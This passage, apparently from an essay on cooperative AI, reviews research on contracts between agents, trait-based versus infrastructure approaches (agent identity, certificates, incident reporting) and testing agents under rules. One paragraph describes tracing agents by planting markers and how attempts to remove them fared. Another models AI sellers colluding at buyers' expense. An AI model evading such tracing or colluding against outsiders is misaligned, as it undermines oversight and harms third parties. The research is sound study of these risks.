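
Each player now does better by giving, whatever the other does. A selfish player will also agree to the contract, expecting to get 2 with it and 1 without it. The players have to commit themselves before they act. Merely letting them give away some of their winnings would not have this effect, because a selfish player would still have no reason to give any away.

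Christoffersen and colleagues study games in which every player can see the full state of play. One player proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. They prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the players the largest possible total payoff.

The total may be divided very unequally. Bill could add a signing fee of almost 1 to the contract, leaving him with nearly 3 and Rose with barely more than the 1 she would get without an agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues note that limiting such transfers for fairness may reduce total welfare. The guarantee also fails if two or more players can propose contracts.

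They then trained groups of two, four and eight selfish programs in five games. In one, the programs ate apples that grew only if some of them cleaned a nearby river, and a program could earn a payment under a contract for each piece of waste it removed. In another, an ambulance could pay the cars in front to let it through. Programs with contracts generally earned far more in total than those without, and often as much as a single controller trained to run the whole group. The main exception was a two-player harvesting game with enough food for both players, which left little conflict for a contract to resolve.

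The more complicated games needed a special training method, and the researchers designed the possible contracts for each game by hand. Their programs couldn't break a contract because the payments happened automatically, whereas real contracts need somebody to check performance. In *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, an experiment with 246 students, competition encouraged people to promise too much when nothing enforced their promises.

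The theorem covers only the welfare of the players. If the two sellers in a market can sign contracts but their customers can't, a contract that penalises price cuts may be best for the sellers. It would solve their prisoner's dilemma and make their customers worse off.

### Traits or infrastructure for AI agents

Researchers have proposed both approaches for AI agents. In its proposal on agent properties, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends studying one trait at a time across many different tasks, instead of running more prisoner's dilemma experiments. Some researchers would study how a trait affects groups, while others would measure how strongly particular agents have it. Earlier research on how traits affect groups found that agents manage shared resources more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do.

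The proposal does not presume that altruism is desirable. It also distinguishes between agents that follow norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them and agents that would follow them anyway, a difference that would matter if the threat of punishment disappeared. Companies may have strong financial reasons to build agents with some risky traits, and in those cases the foundation suggests asking how to limit the damage.

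Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents well is useful but not enough, because agents from many developers will have to deal with one another. They compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Their proposals include:

- linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner;
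- certificates that tell others what an agent can do and which safeguards it has;
- ways for agents to make binding commitments;
- ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

Some of this infrastructure works only if others adopt it too. Chan and colleagues point out that an identity system is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it. Tools for supervising an agent or reversing its mistakes can help the first company that adopts them, even before others do, so they may be a better place to start when resources are short.

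*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a newer way to trace an agent without registering all agents in advance. Distinctive markers are placed in what the agent reads, so that the company supplying the agent can search for them. Simple markers were almost always detectable when nobody tried to hide them. Markers based on meaning survived rewording, and attempts to remove them made the agent worse at its task. The method still needs the supplier's help, so it reduces but does not eliminate the need for universal adoption.

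The two proposals are compatible. The foundation limits its proposal to traits but accepts that infrastructure will also matter, and Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to support safer training. For example, certificates could help agents avoid dealing with others that lack certain safeguards, which would give developers a reason to add those safeguards.

### Combining agents and rules

Conditional cooperation is a reasonable starting point for an agent that will meet strangers, because it gives selfish partners a reason to cooperate. But the agent has to be able to identify its partners. If a cheat can return under a new name, the agent will keep treating it as a newcomer. Reliable identities would prevent this without making agents kinder or harsher. In large groups, conditional cooperators also need a way to penalise one member without hurting the rest.

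Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. Making every agent inclined to punish seems unwise because people often punish the wrong targets, and the sanctioning experiments suggest that a minority of enforcers can be enough. A group can also assign the job to one agent or make payments automatic. Hwang and Bowles suggest that a dislike of inequality may combine with punishment better than altruism does. Free riders often end up richer than contributors, which gives people who dislike inequality an extra reason to punish them. Penalties can also backfire, since Fehr and Rockenbach's results suggest that a threat that mainly serves the person making it can destroy the goodwill of people who would have cooperated anyway.

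Neither reciprocity nor enforcement protects outsiders. In the earlier example with five buyers, sellers who held the price at 7 earned 18 and left the buyers with a gain of 6. If the sellers gave the buyers' gains half the weight of their own profit, they would choose a price of 5. They would earn 16, the buyers would gain 12, and the total would rise from 24 to 28. Concern for the buyers helps here even though the sellers are still colluding, while greater concern for each other would not help. Competition law can protect buyers from sellers who have no such concern, if somebody detects the collusion.

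Developers can find out whether a combination of agents and rules works only by testing the agents under the rules they will face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) criticises developing and testing AI systems in isolation when they will soon interact. A useful test would compare more and less altruistic versions of the same agent under several rules, as in the table of subsidies and punishments, and count the payoffs of outsiders as well as participants.

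Such a test should also vary the share of agents that are altruistic or subject to the rule. In Brown's traffic networks, the greatest possible harm occurs when half the agents are altruistic, so a trial in which all of them are could miss it. The trial should run long enough for a rule's effects to emerge, because stopping the sanctioning experiment after four rounds would have made sanctions look harmful. Testers should also keep observing the agents for some time after removing a rule, since parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine ended.
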